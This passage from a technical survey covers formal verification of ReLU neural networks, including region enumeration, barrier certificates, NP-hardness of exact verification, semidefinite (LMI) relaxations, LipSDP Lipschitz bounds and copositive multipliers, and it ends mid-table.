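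The epidemic model is weaker evidence of good scaling than it appears. Its state lies in the cube [0, 1]^10 with the origin at a corner, and the nonlinear term only slows the spread. So whenever the linearised epidemic dies out, a sum of the infection levels with suitable positive weights is a Lyapunov function, and it needs only one region. Fossil, a tool that trains networks with square activations, was faster on the versions with three and four state variables but ran out of time on those with eight or more.

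Enumeration alone can handle larger networks. Hyperlyve listed all 39,835 regions of a collision-avoidance network with 300 units and five inputs in 8 seconds, and 6.4 million regions of a network with 512 units and eight inputs in under 16 minutes. The two competing tools, Relucent and RPM, both timed out on the larger network. The claimed speed-up of more than 150 times is over Relucent, the slower of the two, on the collision-avoidance network. The speed-up over RPM there is 44 times, and on the smallest networks Relucent or RPM was slightly faster than Hyperlyve.

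The predecessor, HyParLyVe, handled one hidden layer. With 80 units and four state variables, it found 876,655 regions, about half the formula's maximum of 1,666,981, and accepted the function after 1,519 seconds. α,β-CROWN reached no verdict in two hours. HyParLyVe lists every region exactly, but it searches for the maximum of dV/dt in each one with a sampling-based optimiser, so it can accept an invalid function if the samples miss a violation. Wayment and colleagues call the method sound and complete, whereas the Hyperlyve paper describes it as sound only in the limit of dense sampling and replaces the optimiser with certified bounds.

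### Barrier certificates

A verifier has to check fewer activation regions when the property concerns only the boundary of a set. A barrier certificate is a function h that is non-negative at every permitted starting state and negative at every unsafe state, such that no trajectory leaves the set C = {h ≥ 0}. A continuous trajectory can leave C only by crossing h = 0, so the verifier only has to check regions that touch this boundary.

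Corners of the boundary cause the difficulty because several regions meet there. If n regions share a point, they form 2^n − 1 combinations, and an exact method from 2023 had to consider them all. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue et al., 2025) proves that checking each region separately is enough. Let w_i be the gradient of h in region i. Under mild conditions on C, trajectories stay in C if and only if w_i·f(x) ≥ 0 at every boundary point of every region that contains a full piece of the boundary, not just an edge or a corner of it. The inequalities at a corner follow from those in the adjoining regions because f is continuous.

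The algorithm finds a boundary point by repeatedly halving a line segment between a safe and an unsafe state, and then follows the boundary from region to region through shared facets. For linear dynamics, a linear program checks each region. For nonlinear dynamics, an optimiser first looks for a violation, and the solver dReal then tries to prove that none exists. dReal works with a numerical tolerance and may fail to determine whether a violation exists.

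On a two-dimensional system with 32 units, Ren and colleagues' check took 3.9 seconds, compared with 24 seconds for the 2023 method. On a six-dimensional system, their check took 31,113 seconds, almost nine hours, to reject a certificate with only 24 units, while the 2023 method ran out of memory. The check removes one exponential factor, but its running time still depends on the number of regions, which grows quickly with the dimension.

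*SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reduces that number during training by penalizing differences in activation patterns between nearby training points close to the boundary. For a spacecraft docking problem with six state variables and four layers of eight units, the strongest penalty cut the boundary regions from 6,371 to 627 without shrinking the certified safe set. With two layers of 16 units, verification timed out without the penalty but succeeded with it, at 13,930 regions. In one obstacle-avoidance network, however, the penalty shrank the certified set by about 6%.

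SEEV also tests each region with quick sufficient conditions before trying the exact ones. It verified an eight-dimensional system with 3,984 boundary regions in 22 seconds, while the 2023 method took more than three hours. Unlike Ren and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues must still check the places where regions meet, because their system has a control input chosen at each state. Two adjoining regions may each permit safe inputs at their shared border but have none in common.

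### Why exact answers are hard

If P ≠ NP, no procedure can give exact answers for every ReLU network in polynomial time. This follows because Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short witness that can be checked quickly. Here the question is whether some input violates the property, and the witness is that input. NP-completeness means that every other problem in NP can be translated efficiently into this one, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for them all.

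*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows how a small network can encode a logical puzzle. The puzzle is whether a formula with m clauses can be satisfied, where each clause requires at least one of three literals (variables or their negations) to be true. Each variable becomes a network input between 0 and 1. For each clause, three ReLUs add 1/3 for each true literal, and a fourth subtracts the surplus if more than one is true. A satisfied clause contributes exactly 1/3 and an unsatisfied one contributes nothing. Fractional inputs don't raise the maximum, because rounding each of them to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. The maximum output is m/3 if some assignment satisfies the whole formula, and at most (m − 1)/3 otherwise. A verifier that decides exactly whether the output stays below m/3 − 1/6 therefore also decides whether the formula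 has a solution.

Yarbrough and colleagues prove related theorems for Lyapunov functions. Checking that a ReLU network V is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere is co-NP-complete, which means that finding a violation is NP-complete. For the decisive step they cite a theorem of 1987 by Murty and Kabadi about quadratic programs, without translating it to ReLU networks. The clause network supplies a direct argument. Let g be its output and define

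V(x) = min(|x₁| + … + |x_n|, m/3 − 1/6 − g(x))

on the cube [0, 1]^n, which a ReLU network can compute. If the formula has no solution, the second term is at least 1/6 everywhere, so V is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere. If an assignment other than all-false solves the formula, V equals −1/6 there. (One can test the all-false assignment separately.)

They also prove that checking the decrease of V is co-NP-complete. This time the difficulty comes from the dynamics, since deciding whether a quadratic function reaches zero on a polytope is NP-complete even with a single region. Completeness assumes that every violation has a short witness, which arbitrary smooth dynamics don't guarantee, so "co-NP-hard" is the safer description.

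Every unsafe ReLU network has a short witness, an input that violates the safety property. If every safe network also had a short, quickly checkable certificate, NP would equal co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt. If they are right, a verifier that accepts only when it finds such a certificate will fail to accept some safe networks, however long it searches.

These theorems don't apply directly to the slope-box check. Checking all 2^n vertices is slow, but that alone doesn't show that every method is slow.

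### Relaxing the premises

The simplest way to avoid this hardness is to fix the number of inputs, d. R(n, d) then grows no faster than a polynomial in n, and so does R(n, d)^L for a fixed number of layers. When the condition is piecewise affine, a linear program settles each region, so exact verification takes polynomial time. The clause network doesn't contradict this, because it needs one input for every variable in the formula. But the degree of the polynomial rises with d. At the rate Hyperlyve reached on its largest network, about 6,800 regions per second, listing the 1.9 × 10^13 regions for 100 units and ten inputs would take some 90 years. Fixing d doesn't help with a recurrent network with invertible W, because each unit adds an input.

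A verifier can also save work when some units never switch within the domain. If only k units can switch, at most 2^k patterns occur, whatever the size of the network. A recurrent network of 500 units in which 480 keep their state has at most about a million patterns, and checking them all takes about 17 minutes at a millisecond each. The verifier must first prove that trajectories stay in the domain where those 480 units don't switch. In the clause network, every unit that represents a literal switches somewhere in the cube, so requiring that only a few units switch excludes the hard cases.

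Verification remains NP-hard even with a promised margin, where the verifier only has to be right about networks that are clearly safe or clearly unsafe. By Håstad's theorem, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. The corresponding network outputs have maxima of m/3 and at most 0.3m, so the problem is hard even with a gap of 10%. A margin helps more when the network has few inputs. If the output changes by at most L per unit of distance, samples on a fine enough grid can prove safety with margin γ, but the grid needs on the order of (L/γ)^d points for d inputs. Stability has no uniform margin, since dV/dt approaches zero at the equilibrium.

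Soltanalian's result suggests that exact verification remains hard even when a little noise disrupts any coincidences among a network's weights. An adversary chooses a network with weights between −1 and 1. Independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2^−11, about 0.0005, is then added to every weight and bias, and the results are clipped and rounded. If a sound and complete verifier had polynomial expected running time on the noisy version of every such network, NP would be contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Like P = NP, this containment is widely thought to be false.

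The proof uses the 10% gap by placing the safety threshold halfway between the two cases, m/60 from each. Together, the noise on all the weights moves the output by at most about 0.009m on average, roughly half that distance. The chance that noise changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8), so the verifier's answer for the noisy network is almost always correct for the original formula.

This rules out a guarantee based on noise alone, but only in Soltanalian's model. The calculation fails once the noise exceeds about 0.0009, so it doesn't cover noise of, say, 1%. The adversary also still chooses the network, and Soltanalian states that the theorem does not show typical trained networks to be hard. The enumeration results suggest that many are not. A controller with two layers of 64 units and eight inputs, trained on a simulated moon landing, had 734 regions in its domain, although the first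 layer alone could have had about five billion. Such counts describe the networks that people have tried, but don't guarantee that another network will have so few regions.

### Theorems about arbitrary programs

Some impossibility results cover much broader classes of systems. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no algorithm for certifying the safety of highly expressive systems can be sound, complete and tractable at once, and calls this a trilemma. One part of the argument uses Rice's theorem, that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial property of the behaviour of arbitrary Turing machines. Another uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem, that no procedure can list all the logical sentences that hold in every finite structure.

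Both theorems are about infinite classes, and neither implies that any particular member can't be verified. No algorithm decides for every program whether it halts, but it is easy to prove that a program that just prints one line halts. A feedforward ReLU network of finite size isn't a general-purpose computer, and listing its regions decides its piecewise-affine properties in finite time. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a fixed finite structure is decidable but calls it intractable in the worst case. This claim, too, applies only to families of growing problems, because worst-case complexity has no meaning for a single network and a single property.

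The paper's boundary between easy and hard problems is also doubtful. It says that tractable universal certification is possible for narrow systems that operate over decidable structures, such as the real numbers with addition and multiplication. But ReLU verification is NP-complete, even though it can be written entirely in terms of real numbers and linear inequalities. Unless P = NP, verification therefore becomes intractable well before a system can run arbitrary programs.

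Networks that run repeatedly come closer to arbitrary programs, and Korda's theorem on ReLU controllers already shows that no algorithm decides stability for all of them. The link to programs is that a single number can hold a whole stack of bits. Store the bits b₁, b₂, … as

s = (2b₁ + 1)/4 + (2b₂ + 1)/4² + …

Clipping 4s − 2 to [0, 1] then gives the top bit. Pushing a bit b changes s to s/4 + (2b + 1)/4, and popping the top bit b₁ changes it to 4s − 2b₁ − 1. A small network can perform these operations with affine maps and clipping. With two stacks and some control units, it can simulate any Turing machine when applied repeatedly.

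Even for one fixed, narrow network, it can therefore be undecidable which of infinitely many starting states eventually lead to a halt. The construction needs unlimited time and exact numbers of unlimited length. With 32-bit numbers, a network of n units has at most 2^(32n) states, so every run eventually repeats a state, and following the run until then gives the answer in principle.

A contracting network cannot implement such a machine, even with exact numbers. Removing a bit from the stack multiplies the difference between two stored numbers by four, whereas contraction shrinks differences between states. With constant input, the effect of the starting state fades, so the network cannot give different answers to different programs stored in that state.

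## How a semidefinite relaxation replaces the vertices, and what it rejects

A semidefinite relaxation replaces the 2^n vertex inequalities with a single inequality on a matrix with 2n rows. A solver can handle this inequality in polynomial time. The verifier stays sound, but it rejects some networks that pass at every vertex.

### One inequality for the whole slope box

Take two trajectories with difference e, and let v be the difference between their activations, so that de/dt = −e + v. Let z = We be the difference between the units' inputs. Every slope lies between 0 and 1, so each v_i lies between 0 and z_i, which is the same as saying

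v_i(z_i − v_i) ≥ 0 for every unit i.

The squared length e'Pe changes at the rate −2e'Pe + 2e'Pv. The network contracts in the metric P if this rate is negative whenever e is not zero and all n slope conditions hold.

The S-procedure is a standard way to prove such a statement. It gives each slope condition a nonnegative weight λ_i, called a multiplier, and adds the weighted conditions to the rate. It then requires

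−2e'Pe + 2e'Pv + 2 Σ λ_i v_i(z_i − v_i) < 0

for all e and v that are not both zero, whether or not they satisfy the slope conditions. Because z = We, the left side is a quadratic function of e and v together. The requirement is therefore an LMI:

[[−2P, P + W'Λ], [P + ΛW, −2Λ]] ≺ 0

Here Λ is the diagonal matrix of multipliers, the inner brackets are block rows, and ≺ 0 means negative definite.

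To prove that this test is sound, let v = DWe for any D in the slope box. Each added term then equals 2λ_i d_i(1 − d_i)z_i², which is never negative. If the total is negative, the remaining part, −e'M(D)e, must be negative too, so M(D) is positive definite for every D in the box. At a vertex, every d_i is 0 or 1, so the added terms are zero.

Gokhale and colleagues derive this LMI from a general lemma about a linear system in a loop with a nonlinearity. To prove contraction at rate c, they replace −2P with −2(1 − c)P. For given weights, the LMI is linear in the unknowns P and Λ. If the weights W are also unknown, it is linear in P, Λ and S = ΛW, so a solver can search for the weights at the same time. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) shows that every condition in this family becomes an LMI after a similar change of variables.

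### What fixed multipliers lose

The S-procedure is lossless when there is only one slope condition. For a single unit with weight w and P = 1, the LMI is 4λ > (1 + wλ)². Some positive λ satisfies it exactly when w < 1, which is the whole safe set. For example, λ = 1 works when w = −2.

With two or more units, the converse can fail. To see why, fix e and write p = Pe. The v that makes the left side largest can be worked out one unit at a time, and the result is that the LMI holds exactly when, for every nonzero e,

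min over D of e'M(D)e > Σ (|p_i| − λ_i|z_i|)² / (2λ_i).

The vertex check only requires the left side to be positive, so the sum on the right is what the relaxation loses. The sum is zero if λ_i = |p_i|/|z_i|, but that ratio usually changes with e, and the LMI has to use the same λ_i for every e. With a single unit the ratio is constant, so the LMI test is exact.

### The two-unit example again

The matrix W with rows (−1, 2.8) and (1.15, −1), called W_a above, passes at all four vertices with P = I. To apply the LMI, let K be the inverse of Λ, with diagonal entries k₁ and k₂. Eliminating e from the LMI leaves the equivalent condition

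4K − (K + W)(K + W)' ≻ 0.

The diagonal entries of this matrix are 0.16 − (k₁ − 3)² and 6.6775 − (k₂ − 3)². Both must be positive, so k₁ lies between 2.6 and 3.4, and k₂ is greater than about 0.416. The off-diagonal entry has size 1.15(k₁ − 1) + 2.8(k₂ − 1), which is about 0.205 at the two lower limits and increases with k₁ and k₂.

A 2×2 matrix is positive definite only if the product of its diagonal entries exceeds the square of the off-diagonal entry. Let u be the amount by which k₂ exceeds its lower limit. The product is then at most 0.83u, while the square is more than 1.14u. No choice of multipliers satisfies the LMI, so it rejects W_a for P = I.

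Each direction has a suitable multiplier for unit 2, but no single value of λ₂ works for both. For e = (0.7, 1), the left side of the loss formula is only 0.04, and unit 2's term exceeds that unless λ₂ > 2.73. For e = (2, −1), the left side is 10, but z₂ is 3.3, and unit 2's term exceeds 10 unless λ₂ < 2.41.

In this metric, differences between trajectories shrink by at least 1.3% per unit of time, but the LMI can prove only that they grow by no more than about 1.6%. The relaxation gap in the rate is therefore only about 0.03, but it is enough to turn a pass into a rejection.

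Now take P = diag(0.411, 1) and Λ = P/1.2. The condition becomes

4.8P⁻¹ − (1.2I + W)P⁻¹(1.2I + W)' ≻ 0,

and the matrix on the left has rows (3.74, −1.12) and (−1.12, 1.54). Its diagonal entries are positive and its determinant is about 4.5, so the LMI accepts the network comfortably. The rejection came from pairing the multipliers with the metric P = I, and W_a itself was never at fault.

This metric works because 0.411 is about 1.15/2.8. Measuring length with P amounts to rescaling the first coordinate by the square root of that ratio, which makes W symmetric. Gokhale and colleagues show that their conditions recover the best possible rate for symmetric weights. P needs off-diagonal entries to reach that rate here. With rows (0.737, −0.641) and (−0.641, 1.794) for P, and Λ = diag(0.411, 1), the LMI proves contraction at a rate of 0.206, the upper limit for any metric.

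### A network that the LMI rejects in every metric

Searching for P and Λ together doesn't always remove the loss. One counterexample is a ring of three units, each of which excites one neighbour and inhibits the other, so W has rows (0, b, −b), (−b, 0, b) and (b, −b, 0). With P = I, the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of DW is b/√2 at the six mixed vertices and 0 at the other two. The vertex check therefore accepts every b from 0 up to √2, or about 1.414. The LMI accepts only b < 2/√3, or about 1.155, for any P and Λ.

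The proof uses the symmetry of the ring. Renaming the units in a circle leaves W unchanged, so if some P and Λ satisfy the LMI, their rotated versions do too. The LMI is linear in P and Λ, so the average of the three versions also satisfies it. The averaged Λ is λI, and the averaged P multiplies any vector whose components sum to zero by a number p. W maps each such vector to a perpendicular one √3·b times as long, so the LMI requires 4pλ > p² + 3b²λ², which has a solution only if 3b² < 4.

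The relaxation fails to exclude a behaviour that the network can't produce. For e = (2, −1, −1), the input differences are z = b(0, −3, 3). Unit 1 receives the same input in both trajectories, so its activation can't differ. But with equal multipliers, the relaxation enforces only the sum of the slope conditions, and the activation differences v = b(1.73, −2.37, 0.63) satisfy that sum. Unit 1 violates its condition by 3b², while the other two units satisfy theirs by a margin of 1.5b² each. With this impossible v, the difference e would grow whenever b > 1.155.

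At b = 1.3, for example, every pair of trajectories converges at a rate of at least 0.08 in Euclidean distance, but the LMI finds no certificate. If b is uniform between 0 and 1.414, the vertex check with P = I accepts every network and the LMI accepts 82% of them. Gokhale and colleagues call their conditions sharp, but their theorem states only that the conditions are sufficient. The ring shows that they are not necessary for contraction over the slope box.

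### Discrete time with a diagonal metric

There is an important case where the relaxation and the vertex check agree. In discrete time, with x(k+1) = φ(Wx(k) + b), the next difference between two trajectories is v itself. The vertex condition is W'DPDW ≺ P, and the LMI is

[[−P, W'Λ], [ΛW, P − 2Λ]] ≺ 0.

Suppose P is diagonal with entries p_i. The squared length of the next difference is then Σ p_i d_i² z_i², which is largest when every slope d_i is 1. It is therefore enough to check the vertex D = I, where the condition is W'PW ≺ P. Setting Λ = P in the LMI gives the same condition, so one inequality with n rows replaces all 2^n vertex inequalities.

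This argument doesn't carry over to continuous time, where a mixed vertex may fail even though D = I passes.

The agreement holds only for diagonal metrics, which can be a poor choice. Gokhale and colleagues show that W'PW ≺ P with a diagonal P, a property known as Schur diagonal stability, is also what the LMI requires when slopes may lie anywhere between −1 and 1. With a diagonal metric, the condition is therefore no easier to satisfy when the activations never decrease.

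When both rows of W are (k, −k) with k > 0, each step multiplies the difference e₁ − e₂ by k(d₁ − d₂), which is at most k in size, so the network contracts for every k < 1. A diagonal P accepts only k < 0.5, because it must also cover a slope of −1 in one unit and 1 in the other, which would double the factor. With P free, the LMI accepts every k < 1, so the diagonal metric causes the whole loss in this example. For small enough ε > 0, the LMI holds with Λ = (1 + ε)I and a P with rows (1 + ε, −1) and (−1, 1 + ε).

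Gokhale and colleagues prove that if W satisfies the discrete-time LMI with differences shrinking by a factor ρ per step, it also satisfies the continuous-time LMI with rate (1 − ρ²)/2.

### The cost of the basic LMI

The symmetric matrix P has n(n + 1)/2 free entries and Λ has n, which makes 1,325 unknowns for 50 units. A standard interior-point solver repeatedly solves a linear system with one row and one column per unknown. At this size, the system's matrix takes up 14 megabytes, while the vertex check is already infeasible.

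Polynomial growth can still be steep. With 1,000 units there are 501,500 unknowns, and a dense solver matrix takes about 2 terabytes at eight bytes per entry. Factorising it takes about 4 × 10^16 operations, or nearly 12 hours on a machine that performs a trillion per second. Thirty iterations would take about two weeks. Doubling the number of units multiplies the memory by 16 and the factorisation time by 64.

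Almost all of these unknowns are entries of the metric P. Fixing P leaves only the n multipliers, and restricting P to be diagonal leaves 2n unknowns, so either shortcut shrinks the solver matrix for 1,000 units to 32 megabytes or less. Both shortcuts can reject networks that the full search accepts, as W_a and the last discrete-time example show.

### LipSDP

The same relaxation is better known from work on feedforward networks, where it bounds the Lipschitz constant, the smallest L such that ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y. For a neural controller, L limits how strongly the control input can react to a change in the state, so an upper bound on L can help prove that the whole loop is stable. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) point out in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* that calculating L exactly is NP-hard.

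The simplest upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of the largest singular values of its weight matrices. It takes little compute, but it can be too large because it multiplies the maximum stretch of every layer, even when the direction one layer stretches most is not the one the next layer stretches most. For example, the function f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but the bound is √2 · √2 = 2.

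Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced LipSDP to get tighter bounds. For a network f(x) = W₁φ(W₀x + b₀) + b₁ with one hidden layer, it minimises L² subject to

[[−L²I, W₀'Λ], [ΛW₀, W₁'W₁ − 2Λ]] ⪯ 0,

where Λ is again a diagonal matrix of multipliers. For the small function above, Λ = I gives L = 1, which is exact. Deeper networks get one block row per layer, and only neighbouring layers share nonzero blocks.

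The original paper describes three versions of LipSDP. LipSDP-Neuron uses one multiplier per neuron. LipSDP-Layer uses one per layer, which makes it faster but gives a looser bound. LipSDP-Network adds a multiplier for every pair of neurons, and Fazlyab and colleagues present it as the most accurate version.

LipSDP-Network is unsound because its extra multipliers rely on a false lemma, which assumes that the difference between two neurons satisfies its own slope condition. If the inputs of two ReLUs both rise by 1 but only one unit is on, the difference between their inputs stays the same while the difference between their outputs changes. For the small function above, which rises from 0 to 1, the pair multiplier lets the program certify a Lipschitz constant arbitrarily close to zero.

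Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, mention the error and its later correction. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) restricts the multipliers to a diagonal matrix and notes that this differs from the original theorem. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still refers to the original lemma for its set of multipliers, so anyone who implements LipSDP should check which multipliers they are using. The Neuron and Layer versions use diagonal multipliers and are sound.

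In the experiments of Fazlyab and colleagues, LipSDP-Neuron took 28 seconds for one hidden layer of 1,000 units and 735 seconds for one of 3,000, on a nine-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. LipSDP-Layer took 18 and 473 seconds. These times are much shorter than the estimate for the contraction LMI because LipSDP measures inputs and outputs in ordinary distance, so it solves only for the multipliers and L², not for a metric P.

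### Where the bounds become loose

Pauli and colleagues list four sources of conservatism in GLipSDP, their extension of LipSDP to other kinds of layers. First, it replaces each activation function with its slope condition, as every method of this type does. Second, it measures differences between layers only with quadratic functions. The other two sources concern convolutional layers. GLipSDP requires the matrices that measure these differences to act the same way at every position in an image, and it handles a finite image as part of an infinite signal.

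The quadratic functions cost nothing relative to LipSDP when the layers are fully connected. Pauli and colleagues treat the layers as time steps of a dynamical system and give each one its own metric X_k, with the condition

[[X_(k−1), −W_k'Λ_k], [−Λ_kW_k, 2Λ_k − X_k]] ⪰ 0.

This is the discrete-time contraction LMI with a metric that changes at every step. Together, these small inequalities provably give the same bound as the single large one. Xue and colleagues had already used the large inequality's pattern of zeros to split it into an equivalent set of smaller ones.

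Fazlyab and colleagues use a cruder split, which does lose accuracy. They cut deep networks into blocks, bound each block's Lipschitz constant separately and multiply the bounds. LipSDP-Neuron handled 500 layers of 100 neurons this way in about 12 minutes. The method loses accuracy because multiplying the bounds forces the use of ordinary distance at every cut, instead of a metric that suits the blocks on both sides.

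The drawback of that requirement shows in an 18-layer residual network (one where layers add their output to their input) that Pauli and colleagues trained to recognise handwritten digits. A search for the steepest change in output showed that the Lipschitz constant is at least 13.32. GLipSDP proved an upper bound of 13.64 in 229 seconds, so its bound is at most 2.4% too high. Splitting the network into blocks took only 4 seconds but gave a bound of 24.4, hardly better than the 26.0 from the product of norms.

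Splitting the single large inequality into small ones saves time only when the network is deep, because every X_k adds unknowns. In tests by Pauli and colleagues, the single inequality was faster for networks of up to about eight layers. For 32 layers of 64 neurons, splitting the network into four groups of eight layers was fastest.

A verifier can avoid the two restrictions by rewriting each convolutional layer as a fully connected one, but the matrices become enormous. On a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, the original LipSDP ran out of memory on every fully convolutional network in the comparison except the smallest, which had two layers and eight channels.

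### Bounds without a solver

Any multipliers that satisfy the LMI prove a sound bound, even if they aren't optimal. Syed and Hu (2025) use this in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* to compute bounds without semidefinite programming. They show that the product of norms corresponds to one choice of multipliers.

ECLipsE-Fast, an earlier method, corresponds to a better choice. It goes through the network once, starting from M₁ = I. At layer k it sets Λ_k = I/s_k, where s_k is the largest eigenvalue of W_kM_k⁻¹W_k', and then calculates

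M_(k+1) = 2Λ_k − Λ_kW_kM_k⁻¹W_k'Λ_k.

The matrix M_k carries information forward from earlier layers, whereas the product of norms treats each layer separately. But the recursion fixes each Λ_k before it reaches the later layers, so the choice of Λ_k isn't optimal in general.

Syed and Hu generalise it in several ways, such as scaling Λ_k by a constant between 0 and 2 or choosing its entries from row sums, which take less computation than eigenvalues. On four networks trained on handwritten digits, their best variant lowered the ECLipsE-Fast bound by 3% to 8%, for example from 18.79 to 17.32. On a random network with 100 layers of 100 neurons, a different variant was best and lowered it from 74.57 to 67.64. Because the best variant depends on the network, they suggest calculating all of them and keeping the smallest bound. Their tables don't include LipSDP's bounds or lower bounds on the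 true constants, so the remaining gap is unknown.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) bounds the Lipschitz constant over a limited region of inputs, which tightens the bound when some units can't use their full range of slopes there. In its test on large networks, the standard versions of LipSDP exceeded the 60-minute limit, so the comparison used LipSDP on blocks of ten layers, with three blocks running in parallel. The most accurate version of the new method gave tighter bounds than the split LipSDP without splitting the network, and a faster version matched LipSDP-Layer with less computation.

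### From a Lipschitz bound back to the loop

The small-gain test can use a Lipschitz bound to prove that a feedback loop is stable. It multiplies the gain of the network by the gain of the system the network controls and accepts if the product is below 1. The control problem stays small however large the network is, but the Lipschitz constant measures only the size of the network's reaction, not its direction. For a single unit, the test requires |w| < 1, so it rejects w = −2 even when the bound on the Lipschitz constant is exact.

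The alternative is to put the slope conditions of every neuron into one LMI together with the equations of the controlled system. This keeps the direction, but the matrix grows with the total number of neurons. As a compromise, *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier layers with a scalable Lipschitz method and keeps the interaction between the network's output and the controlled system in the LMI. The LMI's size then depends on the widths of the last two layers and not on the depth, and the small-gain test is a special case. The conditions are still sufficient but not necessary. To reduce the remaining loss, the method repeatedly adjusts the quantities that link the network's part of the proof to the controlled system's part, which takes more solver runs but doesn't enlarge the LMI.

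## Tightening the relaxation, and what that costs

Exact relaxations exist, but every known one either needs exponentially many constraints or contains a single constraint that is NP-hard to test. Many relaxations lie between these and the basic LMI, and some close most of the gap with moderate computation.

### Full-block multipliers

The basic LMI uses one slope condition per unit, each with a fixed weight. A richer multiplier can also combine different units. As before, let z = We be the differences between the units' inputs in two trajectories, and v the differences between their activations. One can add any quadratic form

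π(z, v) = z'Az + 2z'Bv + v'Cv

to the LMI, as long as π(z, Dz) ≥ 0 for every z and every D in the slope box. The diagonal multipliers are the case A = 0, B = Λ, C = −2Λ.

The requirement on π is that A + BD + DB' + DCD be positive semidefinite. Setting e = 0 in the LMI shows that C must be negative definite. The expression is then concave in D, so checking the vertices is enough, which takes 2^n matrix inequalities with n rows each.

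Scherer's full-block S-procedure, a theorem from robust control, states that these multipliers lose nothing. If W is invertible, the proof is short. Write e = W⁻¹z and choose

π(z, v) = 2e'Pe − 2e'Pv − ε(‖e‖² + ‖v‖²).

The left side of the LMI is then −ε(‖e‖² + ‖v‖²), which is negative. At v = DWe, π equals e'M(D)e minus a small term, so if every M(D) is positive definite, π is nonnegative over the whole box for small enough ε. Full-block multipliers therefore accept W_a with P = I, while diagonal multipliers reject it. But this π restates the original problem, so checking it at the vertices is the same as the exact vertex check.

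A compromise is to divide the units into groups and give each group its own full block. Fifty units in ten groups of five need 320 small matrix inequalities, and five groups of ten need 5,120. Groups of one reduce to the diagonal multipliers, and a single group of 50 needs all 2^50 inequalities.

### Copositive matrices and the ReLU

The slope box treats all activations with slopes between 0 and 1 alike, but a ReLU has further properties. Its output is never negative and never below its input. In a network without biases, where x = 0 is an equilibrium, a proof of convergence to zero can use these facts directly. For example, the product v₁v₂ of two ReLU outputs is never negative. (In this setting z and v are the inputs and outputs themselves, not differences.)

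*A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes every quadratic form π(z, v) that is nonnegative for a layer of n ReLUs. Once we fix which units are on, z and v both depend linearly on the absolute values |z_i|, so π becomes |z|'M|z| for some matrix M. Since the entries of |z| can be any nonnegative numbers, M must be copositive, meaning that x'Mx ≥ 0 for every vector x without negative entries. Each on-off pattern gives one such condition, so there are 2^n in all.

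Quadratic constraints can't describe the ReLU any more closely than this. The only other function that satisfies them all is the flipped ReLU, min(0, z). No quadratic form π can exclude it, because π(z, v) = π(−z, −v).

Copositivity is weaker than positive semidefiniteness and much harder to test. Let G be the adjacency matrix of a graph and J the matrix of ones. By a theorem of Motzkin and Straus, (1 − 1/k)J − G is copositive exactly when the graph has no k + 1 vertices that are all joined to one another. Deciding whether a graph has such vertices is NP-complete, so testing copositivity is co-NP-hard. The problem is also in co-NP, and therefore co-NP-complete, because a nonnegative vector x with x'Mx < 0 is a short witness that M is not copositive.

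The usual relaxation asks for M = S + N, where S is positive semidefinite and N has no negative entries. Any such sum is copositive. The converse holds for matrices with up to four rows but fails at five, where the pentagon gives a counterexample. The pentagon contains no triangle, so the theorem with k = 2 says that the matrix with −1 for each pair of neighbours and 1 everywhere else is copositive. If this matrix were S + N, we could average over the pentagon's symmetries and assume that N has the same entry t for all pairs that aren't neighbours. But no t makes S positive semidefinite, because testing S on the vector of ones gives t ≤ 0.5, and testing it on the vector with entries cos(72° · i) gives t ≥ 0.76.

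Even with this relaxation, the complete set needs 2^n semidefinite constraints, each with its own N. For 20 units, the N matrices alone have about 220 million unknown entries. Vahedi Noori and colleagues describe a smaller subset that needs only one copositive matrix with 2n rows. It uses products of the nonnegative quantities v and v − z. They compared the two sets on a system with four state variables and four ReLUs, whose influence they scaled by a factor α. The smaller set proves stability for α below 0.699, and the complete set up to about 1.10. With only 16 patterns, the computing times were similar, at 17.5 and 22.1 seconds for twenty values of α.

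For differences between two trajectories, as in contraction and Lipschitz bounds, Vahedi Noori and colleagues give 4^n copositivity conditions. But each unit's two inputs can be chosen freely, so pairs of ReLU states produce every difference (z, Dz) with D in the slope box. The complete set of multipliers for differences is therefore the full-block set again. In the contraction LMI, 2^n semidefinite conditions suffice, without copositivity tests.

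Their example is a network with three ReLUs. Diagonal multipliers give a Lipschitz bound of 1.2528 in 0.3 seconds, and the complete set gives 1.1817 in 3.6 seconds. Ten million random pairs of inputs gave a lower bound of 1.1817, so the second bound is tight to the digits given. Multiplying out the weights with all three units on also gives 1.1817.

The exponent depends on the number of switches, which needn't equal the number of units. A Householder activation reflects its whole input vector when that vector lies on one side of a hyperplane, so it has a single switch. Two semidefinite conditions describe all the quadratic constraints it satisfies, in any dimension.

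### From linear to completely positive programs

Similar relaxations exist for input-output verification, where the verifier minimises a linear function of a feedforward network's output over a polytope of inputs. Each ReLU has two nonnegative quantities, its output λ⁺ and the difference λ⁻ between its output and its input. The constraints λ⁺λ⁻ = 0 are the only nonlinear part of the problem.

| Program | What it requires | Polynomial time | Gap |
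| --- | --- | --- | --- |
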